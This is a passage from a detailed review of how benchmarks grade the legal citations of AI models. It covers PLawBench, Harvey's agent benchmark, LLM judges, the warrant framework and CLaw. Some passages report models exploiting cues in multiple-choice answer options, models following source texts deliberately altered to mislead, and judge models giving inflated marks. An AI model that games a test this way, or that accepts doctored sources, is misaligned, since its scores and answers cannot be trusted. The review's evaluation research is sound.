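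Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) replaced the earlier study's questions and marking. Practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions with model answers and checklists, but a language model now does the grading. Waters had said that the company wanted to automate more of the process, but that "there won't ever be a pure automated answer for this" (*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*). Lawyers now contribute to the marking by writing the checklists and testing the grader. When three experts marked the same answers, each expert agreed with the majority 83.4% of the time on average. The level of disagreement in the 2025 study, which was not published, may have been similar.

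An answer passes the new benchmark only if it meets every criterion on the checklist. Citations don't have a 40% weight, but an answer that omits an authority the checklist requires fails, however accurate the rest is. Claude Opus 5 led on 17 August 2026, passing 55.29% of questions. With partial credit, as in the 2025 study, it scored 90.58%. Vals AI prefers the stricter pass rate because a partly correct answer can read as sound while omitting a critical point.

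Questions that require reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states, are still the hardest. Every model scored 6 to 17 points lower on them than on the rest. Across all models, the pass rate was 20.7% on these questions, against 28.4% overall. It was 27.3% on questions about whether a rule is still good law, close to the average, so outdated law seems to be less of an obstacle for these systems than it was for the tools in the Stanford study. The newer systems can search for up to three hours per question, and the best of them made about 40 to 170 tool calls on each.

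## Simulated legal work graded by checklists

Vals AI's 2026 research benchmark replaced grading by lawyers with checklists that a language model applies. Two other benchmarks from 2026 use the same method on simulated legal work, in which the tested model advises a client, drafts a court document or reviews the contracts in a takeover.

Such a checklist is also called a rubric. For the road contract, it might contain these criteria:

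- The report states that the bureau split one project into three to avoid a tender.
- It cites Article 4 of the Tendering and Bidding Law for this finding.
- It cites the article in Chapter V that sets the penalty.
- It explains that the whole road cost enough to require a tender.

The grader can answer yes or no to each criterion, regardless of how the model phrased its report. A wrong article number fails the second criterion, though it barely lowers a ROUGE score.

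### PLawBench

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLawBench*, present 850 questions in Chinese from 13 practical scenarios, with about 12,500 criteria. Many of them work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested. The clients' accounts are deliberately messy, with missing facts and misused legal terms. The law a model cites counts differently in each of the three tasks:

| Task | Questions | Criteria | Points for the cited law |
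|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a client follow-up questions | 60 | 550 | None |
| Analyse a case | 750 | 11,000 | 5 for each expected law or article |
| Draft a claim or a defence | 40 | 900 | Minus 10 for each wrong, misstated or invalid provision |

Thirty-nine lawyers and doctoral students adapted the cases from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' files. They spent about three hours on each question, and about 2,550 hours in all. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that hand-written rubrics are hard to scale up because they take so much work. Their survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, shares several authors with PLawBench.

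In one case analysis, a couple divorced on paper so that they could buy a home and keep their public rental housing. They went on living together, and the model has to decide who owns some lottery winnings. The checklist is worth 80 points, and one answer earned 49:

| Part of the answer | Available | Earned | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 | 10 | The winnings belong to both, half each (met) |
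| Case facts | 20 | 10 | The motive for the divorce (missing) |
| Reasoning | 30 | 24 | Whether a serious misunderstanding affected a receipt (missing) |
| Statutes | 20 | 5 | Article 308 of the Civil Code (cited), Article 303 (not cited) |

A judge model without the checklist gave 76.5 points for this case. Statutes are worth a quarter of the marks but account for 15 of the 31 points lost. Each expected provision is worth 5 points and each reasoning step 10, because Shi and colleagues wanted scores to depend mainly on how a model connects the facts to the rule.

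The published scale for case analysis has no deduction for a wrong or invented provision, so a model could list twenty articles to cover the four expected ones. In a court document, the model would lose 10 points for each bad citation.

Some questions also require the reasoning in a fixed order, and steps out of order get no credit. In a dispute over a cryptocurrency mining machine, the expected answer first establishes that the contract is void and then bases the refund on Article 157 of the Civil Code. One model skipped the question of validity and treated the contract as binding, so it cited the wrong law, the rules on breach.

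### The ten models' scores

The score is the share of available points that a model earns. Shi and colleagues describe ten models, but their results table lists 24. The table's last three columns cover only the case analyses.

| Model | Overall | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.67 | 88.26 | 60.38 | 48.59 |
| GPT-5 | 67.76 | 86.21 | 60.27 | 34.18 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 66.35 | 77.79 | 65.00 | 46.42 |
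| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.88 | 88.32 | 64.05 | 47.22 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.75 | 90.97 | 62.75 | 45.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.05 | 78.48 | 64.49 | 43.15 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 62.82 | 88.68 | 59.93 | 41.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.97 | 82.89 | 61.64 | 43.27 |
| Kimi K2 | 57.27 | 80.96 | 56.66 | 40.27 |
| GPT-4o | 35.76 | 67.90 | 34.46 | 15.82 |

All 24 models scored lower on statutes than on any other part of the case analysis. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 53.61, so it cited only about half of the provisions the experts expected. In a review of 200 low-scoring answers, all six models examined left out core statutes, and five cited old or repealed versions.

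GPT-5.2's first place is uncertain because its published drafting average is 68.58, while its scores for claims (58.25) and defences (63.42) average 60.84. Using 60.84 would put its overall score at 67.35, just behind GPT-5. The 40 drafting questions make up 30% of the overall score, so a misprint there can change the ranking.

### Choosing the judge

Three legal experts graded each response in a sample that covered at least 10% of the case analyses, 20 court documents and 80 consultations. Shi and colleagues then compared three language models with the experts, using Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step:

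| Candidate judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |

They chose Gemini 3.0 Pro, which was also one of the models under test. It was the only candidate without a weak result, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on case analysis. Each expert's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.84 to 0.88, but that average includes the expert's own scores, which raises the correlation.

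Correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that gave every response 10 points too many would still have a correlation of 1 with the experts. The comparison used total scores, so it doesn't show whether the judge marked the statutes as the experts did.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

On 6 May 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced a benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms (LawNext, *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB*, 2026). The benchmark has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and over 75,000 grading criteria.

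In each task, an agent (a model that can open files, run programs and write documents) gets a folder of client documents and a short instruction like one a partner would give a junior lawyer. One task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent has to find the clauses in Crestview's contracts that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The folder holds eight material contracts among less relevant papers.

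The checklist for this memo has 57 criteria on nine issues that the makers planted in the documents. To meet one criterion, the memo must state that an exclusive licence would become non-exclusive after the sale. To meet others, it must include the total financial exposure and a timeline of the consents the buyer needs. Across the benchmark, criteria cover facts, conclusions, citations, severity ratings, deadlines, dollar amounts and formatting.

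Harvey has not published how many criteria concern citations. The agent works from a closed set of documents, so the authority in a task like Crestview is mostly a contract clause that the agent can read. The task is a good test of reading a large file, but a weaker test of finding a statute that is not among the documents.

An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report covering eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or surface after closing.

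Harvey also uses the benchmark to evaluate its own products, and others use it to train models. Since part of the benchmark is public, the published scores come from a separate set of tasks that Harvey keeps private. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, reported on 26 May that the tested models completed less than 10% of these tasks. Two outside companies have since run the private tasks with their own modifications:

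| Date (2026) | Run by | Best model | Tasks completed (%) | Criteria met (%) | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Harvey | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1 | Not published | Models from several families |
| 7 July | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2 | 93.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 19 November | Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08 | 96.30 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) and the November ones from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). The rise is probably real, but the three set-ups differ. Artificial Analysis left out Harvey's document tools and required exact file names. Claude Fable 5.2, a later version of the model that led in July, completed only 5.00% of tasks in Vals AI's run, which suggests the set-up affects the results a good deal.

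### Sixty-two criteria at 95%

Dividing 75,000 criteria by 1,200 tasks gives about 62 per task. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, and that success on one does not affect the others. Its chance of completing a task is:

0.95^62 ≈ 0.042

A model that gets 19 out of 20 criteria right therefore completes about 4% of tasks. To complete half of them, it would need a 98.9% chance of meeting each criterion.

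Gemini 4 Argon met 96.30% of criteria. The same calculation predicts that it would complete 9.7% of tasks, but it completed 27.08%, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. This is plausible because an agent that overlooks one contract fails every criterion about it, while other tasks contain nothing so easy to miss. The number of criteria also varies from task to task.

The 96% and 27% figures describe the same work. The lower figure is closer to what a partner wants to know, which is how many memos need no correction. But under this rule a memo fails for a formatting choice just as it does for a missing authority, so neither figure shows how often the legal basis was wrong.

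Requiring agents to meet every criterion also magnifies mistakes in the checklist. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 private tasks had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also found that the judges could not see tracked changes in Word files, so they could not properly grade tasks that asked for marked-up contracts.

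The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, a perfect memo would pass only 54% of the time (0.99^62).

### Unforeseen authorities and unlisted errors

With a checklist, as with a list of expected articles, an answer earns credit only for points the writers thought of. In the lottery case, the judge without the checklist credited the answer for relying on Articles 308 and 309 of the Civil Code. Article 309 covers the size of co-owners' shares when they have not agreed on them, so it arguably supports the expected conclusion that each party gets half. The answer scored 5 out of 20 with the checklist, probably because Article 308 was the only one of the two listed. Shi and colleagues accept that legal questions seldom have a single correct answer, but they instruct the judge to look for the checklist's content and to infer nothing.

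Checklist writers can reduce this problem by listing alternative sources, though they still have to anticipate every acceptable one. The examiners of Brazil's bar association do this. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) reproduces their official marking table for a question about a convicted person who has died. A candidate who explains that death ends the punishment can get the 0.10 points for the legal basis by citing the Criminal Code, the Constitution or the American Convention on Human Rights.

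As in the AI Act benchmark, errors that no criterion mentions do not lower the score. A report on the road contract could meet all four criteria above and still falsely state that Article 5 bars the builder from public work for ten years. In August, Thomson Reuters criticised benchmarks that rely only on yes-or-no criteria for this reason, giving the example of a real authority cited for a claim it does not support. The company was promoting its own benchmark, CoCoBench, but the criticism is fair. A writer can draft a criterion to check whether an authority supports a claim, but only for claims the writer expects.

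PLawBench's deduction for bad citations in court documents is one remedy, because it applies to any provision the model cites. But it makes grading much harder, because the judge receives the client's story, the criteria and the draft, but not the text of the laws. The judge therefore has to recall whether an unexpected article exists and what that article provides.

### How well LLM judges agree with lawyers

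A human reviewer upheld all 50 sampled decisions by the judge in the AI Act challenge. Larger comparisons in law show more disagreement. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and a judge model applied the same criteria to answers from six models on 50 questions. The judge's decisions matched the experts' on 79.36% of individual criteria (kappa 0.589), and its ranking of the models was close to theirs. Mistakes on single criteria partly cancel out in an average, so a judge like this can rank models reasonably well, but it is too unreliable for a rule that requires an answer to meet every criterion.

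In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model graded answers to questions about statutes and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers. When they disagreed, the model was usually stricter. It rejected 10.8% of all answers after the humans had accepted them, often because an answer was correct but not specific enough, and accepted only 0.9% that the humans had rejected. The human raters were two of the researchers, who could consult the official answer and the relevant legal documents.

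*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o's marks with an examining committee's on model-written answers to the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. GPT-4o gave uniformly higher marks. The two broadly agreed on style but differed most on the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic, which GPT-4o rated extremely highly. It also overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee listed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges may be more critical.

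Pires and colleagues were more optimistic. They gave OpenAI's o1 the official Brazilian marking tables and had it mark three handwritten exams that candidates had published online with their official marks:

| Exam | Examiners, out of 10 | o1, out of 10 | Largest gap on one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 | Essay: 0.20 lower, out of 5 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 | Essay: 1.10 higher, out of 5 |
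| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 | Question 4: 0.60 lower, out of 1.25 |

The identical totals in labour law are partly luck. The judge, o1, took off about half of the available marks on one question, and its small additions elsewhere happened to offset this. In civil law, o1 turned a narrow pass (the pass mark is 6) into a comfortable one. All three candidates had passed, so the comparison can't show whether o1 would fail a bad exam. Pires and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The gap also weakens their result that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all 21 exams in their benchmark, since o1 gave those marks.

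The other two judges that PLawBench tested made simpler mistakes. GPT-4o gave 2.00 points for a question worth 1.25, and sometimes added up its own marks wrongly. A program can catch both errors, so PLawBench extracts the judge's points and does the addition itself.

Benchmarks grade answers written by models, and automated judges may be less reliable on those than on answers written by people. *BenGER* (2026) tests reasoning in German law. On average, its judge's scores were almost identical to the mean of blind human reviewers, whose own scores for the same answer typically spanned 23.9 points. The researchers also compared another judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with the expert who had created the material. It was good enough to stand in for a human on human-written answers but failed the same test on model-written ones. The correlation between its scores and the expert's for whether the result was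 correct fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

Lawyers also disagree with each other, and a judge model then tends to take one side. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 Thai bar essay answers. Everybody gave similar marks on ten. On the other five, the official marking rules allowed different readings and the examiners split two to one. On these, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's view. Choosing a judge for its agreement with a human panel, as Shi and colleagues did, builds in this preference. If lawyers were divided on whether an internal manual or a statute is the right basis for an audit finding, such a judge would probably mark one group wrong every time.

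### LeMAJ: judging without a checklist

The judge can instead examine every statement in the answer, including those nobody anticipated. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), at Robin AI, a legal AI company, and Amazon Web Services, developed such a method in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*. They asked four lawyers how they review an answer, and found that the lawyers broke it into separate assertions and checked each one.

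In LeMAJ, a language model does the same with answers to questions about a contract. It splits the answer into "legal data points", labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing. These labels produce four scores:

- correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)
- precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)
- recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)
- relevance = the F1 of precision and recall

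In the published example, about payment terms, the answer makes two correct points and one irrelevant point, and misses one. Correctness is 2/2, or 1. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so relevance is 0.67.

The researchers compared the relevance scores with lawyers' ratings on Robin AI's own contract questions and on 170 answers to questions from LegalBench:

| Method | Correlation, Robin AI's questions | Correlation, LegalBench questions |
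|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.107 | 0.193 |
| BERTScore | 0.174 | 0.055 |
| BARTScore | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| LeMAJ | 0.370 | 0.354 |

The first three rows show the kinds of metric used to grade AuditWen's legal recommendations, and here their scores were almost unrelated to the lawyers' ratings. LeMAJ, which doesn't need a reference answer, did much better, but its correlation of 0.37 means that its scores account for only about 14% of the variation in those ratings.

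LeMAJ can catch errors that a checklist would miss, because it examines the whole answer. The judge needs the right source to check against, which is easy when the question concerns one contract. For the road contract, the judge would first have to find the statute, the regulation and any local rules. Splitting an answer into data points can also lose the citation. In the published example, the answer about payment terms cites clause 6.3 of the contract, but none of the data points includes the clause number, so the judge never checks it.

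## Why a legal basis is harder to grade than a label

A program can grade a category label by comparing it with the answer key, but nobody has found an equally simple way to grade a legal basis. Researchers have tried scores based on wording, lists of articles, yes-or-no answer keys, lawyers' marks and checklists, and each method can pass a bad citation or reject a good one. The main reason is that a citation is right only for a particular claim, on particular facts and at a particular date, and scoring rules rarely account for all three.

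### Labels, phrases and fixed options

AuditWen's benchmark contains a closed version of the road contract problem. In one example from its relation classification task, the model is given a sentence about the Tendering and Bidding Law's ban on splitting a project to avoid a tender. It has to choose the relation between two phrases in the sentence, "avoiding a tender" and "Tendering and Bidding Law", from eight that Huang and colleagues define. The correct choice is the relation between an audit problem and the law that covers it.

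This is easy to grade because the model can choose only from the eight relations, only one of them is correct, and the grading program needs no information about what the law provides. A person had to understand the sentence to label it, but only once.

Label results are also easy to interpret. Without worked examples in the prompt, AuditWen had an accuracy of 0.615 on 117 items and gave no usable label for 35.0% of them. That is 72 right answers, 41 unusable ones and only 4 wrong relations, so its main problem was the form of its replies. The 224 legal recommendations have only similarity scores, which can't be broken down this way.

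However, a task that is easy to grade accurately may not measure what its makers intended. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions on three legal subjects from MMLU, a widely used general test. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 87.3%. Given only the four answer options, without the questions, it still picked the right one 65.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On international law it scored 84.3% without the questions. The model was probably relying on cues in the options, or on having seen the questions in training, so part of its score had little to do with legal reasoning.

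With a legal basis, the grading itself is also uncertain.

### Claim, authority and context

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, describe what a full check of a legal citation would involve. This is the paper that criticised CitaLaw and LegalHalBench for measuring only parts of a legal basis. Its central idea is "warrant", a relation between three things:

W(c, a, k)

- c is a consequential claim, meaning one that could change what the user does. "You have 30 days to appeal" is consequential, but "deadlines vary" usually is not.
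- a is the authority offered for the claim, or a note that there is none.
- k is the context, including the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the kind of user.

An authority is a correct legal basis for a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the context, is current on the date and has the rank that the answer gives it. The context includes the kind of user, so AuditWen's internal and external auditors can cite different authorities for the same finding and both be right.

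Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways in which an answer can fail. Most of them have already occurred in the tests of real models:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source or quotation does not exist | The Jetstar case that Claude 2 invented |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim | Westlaw's answer on *Robers*, where the Court held the opposite |
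| Authority status | The answer gives a weak source the force of controlling law | A blog post in place of the statute |
| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong place | The "doctrine of equivalents" in an answer on Australian patents |
| Temporality | The rule is obsolete or not yet in force | The "undue burden" test after 2022 |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case, the burden of proof or the remedy | An appeal deadline that ignores a motion filed after the judgment |
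| False premise | The answer accepts the user's mistake | Reasons for a dissent that the judge never wrote |
| Overreach | The answer is confident although facts or authority are missing | A filing deadline for a tenant who has not said where they live |

Several provisions may also support the same conclusion, as with the robot manufacturer's question about the EU database, and the answer key may omit valid laws, as the US survey of unemployment insurance did. In principle, a warrant check depends less on a complete key because the grader judges the provision the model cited, but each item in the proposed benchmark still has a list of acceptable authorities. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect some answers to be wrongly rejected because they rely on valid sources missing from the benchmark's stored collection.

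### Degrees of support

A list of expected articles allows only a hit or a miss. The framework has seven labels for how a source bears on a claim. Applied to the road contract, they might look like this:

| Label | Claim in the audit report | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | A bureau may not split a project to avoid a tender | Article 4 |
| Inferential support | Street lamps bought for the road count as part of the construction project | Article 3, read with the definition in the State Council's regulation |
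| Partial support | The bureau broke the law and faces a fine | Article 4, which contains no penalty |
| Contradiction | The bureau was free to split the project to avoid a tender | Article 4 |
| No address | Splitting the project was illegal | Article 5, on openness and fairness |
| Out of scope | The road was above the tender threshold | Shenzhen's local rules, for a road in another city |
| Unsettled | Three contracts signed years apart form one project | Court decisions that conflict |

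Direct and inferential support count as success. Partial support counts only if the answer limits its claim to what the source establishes.

Article 4 appears three times with three different labels, so a list of article numbers is a poor answer key. The labels also solve a problem with F1, which penalises every citation of Article 5 because that article is not on the list. Under the framework, Article 5 is an incorrect basis for the ban on splitting projects but a correct one for a separate remark that the bureau owed bidders openness.

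The grader must decide how much detail of a citation to check, and Liao's matcher and the AI Act program do this differently. Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that a cited document can exist even when the cited paragraph or quotation does not. They ask benchmark makers to state how strict their check is, but leave the question of how strict it should be to later work.

### Thirty days or sixty

The main example is a user who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days if one of the parties is the federal government or one of its agencies, so this user has 60. A user told on day 40 that the limit was 30 days might abandon an appeal they could still file.

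Suppose the reference answer is "You must file the notice of appeal within 60 days of judgment under Rule 4(a)(1)(B)", and a model writes the same sentence with "30 days" and "Rule 4(a)(1)(A)". The methods from the earlier cases would treat this wrong answer very differently:

| Method | Result for the 30-day answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall, as for AuditWen | 0.87 | It shares 13 of the reference's 15 words |
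| Article numbers, as in LawBench | Full marks | The program keeps the 4 and drops the rest |
| Answer and provision together, as in Liao's study | Wrong answer, with a hit or a miss for the provision | It is a hit if the key lists Rule 4 as a whole, and a miss if it lists Rule 4(a)(1)(B) |
| Reference matching, as for the AI Act | 100 on both settings | Strict matching goes only one level down, to Rule 4(a) |
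| Yes-or-no key, as in LaborBench | Wrong | The key would be "no" |
| Human coding, as in the Stanford study | Hallucinated | The answer contains a false statement |
| Existence and relevance, as in LegalHalBench | Pass | The rule is real and deals with appeal deadlines |
| Comparing sentence and source, as in CitaLaw | Full or partial pass | The rule does give 30 days in ordinary cases |
| Lawyers' marks, as in VLAIR | Few marks | The conclusion is wrong and the expected source is missing |
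| Checklist, as in PLawBench and Harvey's benchmark | Fail | A criterion would require 60 days or Rule 4(a)(1)(B) |

A correct answer can score lower when it is graded on wording. "Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days, because the Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency" shares only six words with the reference, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.40.

The methods that caught the error all compared the answer with the correct deadline for this user. They work only if whoever writes the key or marks the answer notices Rule 4(a)(1)(B). The yes-or-no key is the crudest, since it would also accept "No, you have 14 days". Most of the methods that missed the error checked only the citation or whether it fit the sentence.

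If the user's opponent had been a private company, the answer of 30 days and the citation of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) would have been correct. The answer and the source are the same in both cases, so a method that compares only those two must give both the same mark. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want benchmark makers to pair each question with a near miss that differs in one fact, such as the date, the place or the type of party.

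They also score the type of response separately from whether its claims are correct. A good response may combine several of six acts: answering, narrowing the claim, asking for a missing fact, warning, declining and correcting the user. For the appeal against the Department, a good response would give the deadline as 60 days, explain why the usual 30 do not apply, and tell the user to confirm who the parties are and how to count the days. A response that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero on this score, whatever else it does well.

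Finally, errors count according to the harm they could do:

weighted error = weights of the unsupported claims ÷ weights of all claims

Suppose an answer contains two background statements with a weight of 1 each and a deadline with a weight of 5, and only the deadline is wrong. The weighted error is 5/7, or 0.71, although only one claim in three is wrong. These weights are invented. Under the framework, the designers and lawyers behind each benchmark must set the weights before the test. Weights could make a missing penalty article count for more than a missing definition, which F1 cannot do.

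### Eighteen handwritten answers

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels on six questions. Two are the appeals against the Department and against a private company. The others are:

- why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision (she joined the majority)
- whether the "undue burden" test still controls abortion cases
- whether a deadline for bankruptcy appeals is jurisdictional, so that a court must dismiss a late appeal
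- how long a tenant with broken heating has to file a claim, with no place named

They wrote three answers to each question by hand. One applied the usual rule without qualification, one refused to help or gave a general disclaimer, and one stated only what the available law supports. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. The labels they published for each answer add up as follows:

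| Kind of answer | Answers | Real source on the right topic | Claims warranted | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, no qualification | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal or disclaimer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Limited to what the law supports | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All 18 answers passed the checks that their sources existed and were on topic, including five whose legal claims were unwarranted. Every refusal passed the warrant check because it made almost no claims that could be wrong. The framework therefore needs the separate score for the response.

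The pilot gives weaker support to the claim that warrant adds something new. Each answer also has a label for whether the source supports the sentence, which can be "partial". If only full support counts as a pass, this simpler label agrees with the warrant label on all 18 answers. The two differ only if partial support also counts, in which case the simpler label would pass three of the five bad answers. The labels for the 42 separate pairs could show more of a difference than the published summaries for each answer.

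The pilot also tested no model. Its makers wrote the bad answers to fail in particular ways, so it shows only that the labels are usable, as they acknowledge. They say their approach would be less urgent if warrant records on real systems rarely changed the ranking or the diagnosis of errors. They expect the largest differences from existing scores on attribution, authority status, procedural posture and the choice of response, and the smallest on existence and topic.

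### Cost and objections

For a first benchmark of 250 questions, Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours of expert work. A first annotator would spend 10 to 20 minutes on each question, and a lawyer another 20 to 40 minutes on difficult ones. Three prepared answers per question would produce 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claim and authority, each taking about five minutes. The estimate comes from the small pilot, and they accept that hard items may take longer. PLawBench's writers needed about three hours per question, though they also had to adapt the cases.

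A benchmark with a checklist needs most of its expert work only once, because a judge model can then use the checklist to grade any number of systems. Each warrant label applies only to a particular answer, so somebody has to label every new system's answers from scratch. At the pilot's 2.3 pairs per answer and five minutes per pair, labelling 250 answers would take about 50 hours. Real answers would take longer because they are usually much longer than the handwritten ones, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words in the Stanford study.

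A language model could propose the labels, and experts could confirm those for high-risk claims. This would save time, but the model may make the same mistakes as the systems it grades, such as accepting a source only because it is on the right topic.

Taranukhin and Shwartz answer five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| LegalHalBench and CitaLaw already measure this | They measure parts of it, but an answer can pass both with a source from the wrong place, date or rank |
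| Retrieval solves the problem | A tool can find the right text and still claim more than the text establishes |
| Law is too contested for reliable labels | Graders can label a question as unsettled and give credit to an answer that reports the conflict |
| Checking every claim costs too much | Narrow benchmarks, software help and reusable collections of sources can lower the cost |
| The pilot is small and artificial | This is true, and the next step is 20 to 50 questions, several public systems and two annotators per item |

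The reply on retrieval has the most evidence. In both the Stanford study and the LaborBench tests, models made errors even when given the right text.

The reply on contested law is less complete. An "unsettled" label helps when lawyers know that a question is open, but lawyers can also disagree about how far a particular text reaches. The Stanford coders, who used far fewer categories, agreed on the final label for 85.4% of a sample. Agreement will probably be lower with seven support labels and separate records of place, date, rank and stage. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect good agreement on whether a source exists and perhaps poor agreement on inferential support and procedural stage. They propose publishing agreement for each part separately, which would at least show which scores to trust.

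### A corpus of dated statutes

Date and rank are two of the hardest conditions to check, because the grader needs the right version of the right kind of source. For Chinese law, *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects all 306 national statutes in 424 dated versions, split into 64,849 numbered entries down to the subparagraph. This benchmark, usually written CLaw, is unrelated to the warrant framework also abbreviated CLAW (Claim-Law Authority Warrant).

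In one task, a model gets the text of a provision and the date of the law, and must give the provision's number. Of ten general models from 2024 and 2025, Doubao-1.5-Pro did best, naming the right article 58.8% of the time, followed by DeepSeek-V3 (56.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (55.8%). The models' average accuracy was about a third as high when the paragraph also had to be right. LawBench's grading program drops the paragraph number, so its scores would not have shown this difference.

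In a second task, the model gets the number and recites the text. Xu and colleagues scored the recitations by similarity of wording, which raises the same problem as with AuditWen. DeepSeek-R1 recited a paragraph of the Patent Law almost perfectly but changed what the State Council regulates from "procedures, time limits" to "specific measures". Such a change can matter to a lawyer but barely affects the score.

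Other errors came from using outdated versions of laws. When asked for a paragraph of the Civil Procedure Law in its 2017 version, DeepSeek-R1 gave text from an older version. A search tool didn't always help. When asked for Article 82 of the Securities Law as of August 2014, the same model found a web page from December 1998 and identified its date, but used it anyway. The article it found had become Article 89 in the 2005 revision. The correct Article 82 forbids misusing public funds to trade securities.

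The researchers' own commentary is also inconsistent about numbering. One question asks for Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as of 27 June 2017. A revision dated that day took effect on 1 July, so the newest version was not yet in force. According to the commentary, the expected text was Article 11 in 1989 and became Article 12 after the 2014 revision. It gives the same history for the quite different text that Doubao produced, but the two texts cannot both have had the same number. A reference provision therefore needs both a version date and an effective date.

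Xu and colleagues' corpus covers only national statutes, leaving out State Council regulations, local rules and other lower-ranking instruments. A model could use it to answer questions about Article 4 of the Tendering and Bidding Law, but not about the regulation that defines construction projects. Adding the lower-ranking sources would require a ranking suited to Chinese law. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that labels such as "dicta" (remarks in a judgment that do not bind later courts) and "dissent" suit American case law and that each legal system needs its own. They propose recording each source's type, the rank of the body that issued it, its binding force, its dates and its role in the reasoning.

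CLaw also includes a reasoning test with 254 cases that the Supreme People's Court selected as guidance. Doubao, the best of the ten models at naming articles, came seventh on this test. Across all ten, the correlation between naming the right article and the reasoning score was 0.61. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which judged the reasoning, came first and second, so the scores may favour them. Even so, the result fits Liao's finding that a model can give the right answer with the wrong citation, or the right citation with the wrong answer.

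### Altered versions of EU law

Molfetta and colleagues tested how models respond to a source with the wrong content. They built 1,127 multiple-choice questions from pairs of European Union acts, dated 1953 to 2025, in which one act repeals, extends, corrects or otherwise affects the other. Each model answered from memory, then with the true texts of both acts, and then with texts that another model had altered to point towards a wrong option. The prompts with texts included a warning that the texts might contain incomplete or misleading details.

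In one example, a regulation on saithe, a North Atlantic fish, replaced an earlier one in December 1983. The question is which rules then applied to catches of saithe and herring. The new regulation covered saithe, while herring stayed under a separate regulation. The altered text added the word "UNIFORM" to the title, inserted a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages, and removed the provisions on herring from their original place. A reader of this version would conclude that the new regulation covered both fish.

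The researchers ran the same three conditions on medical examination questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model | Law, from memory | Law, true texts | Law, altered texts | Medicine, from memory | Medicine, helpful texts | Medicine, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
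| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
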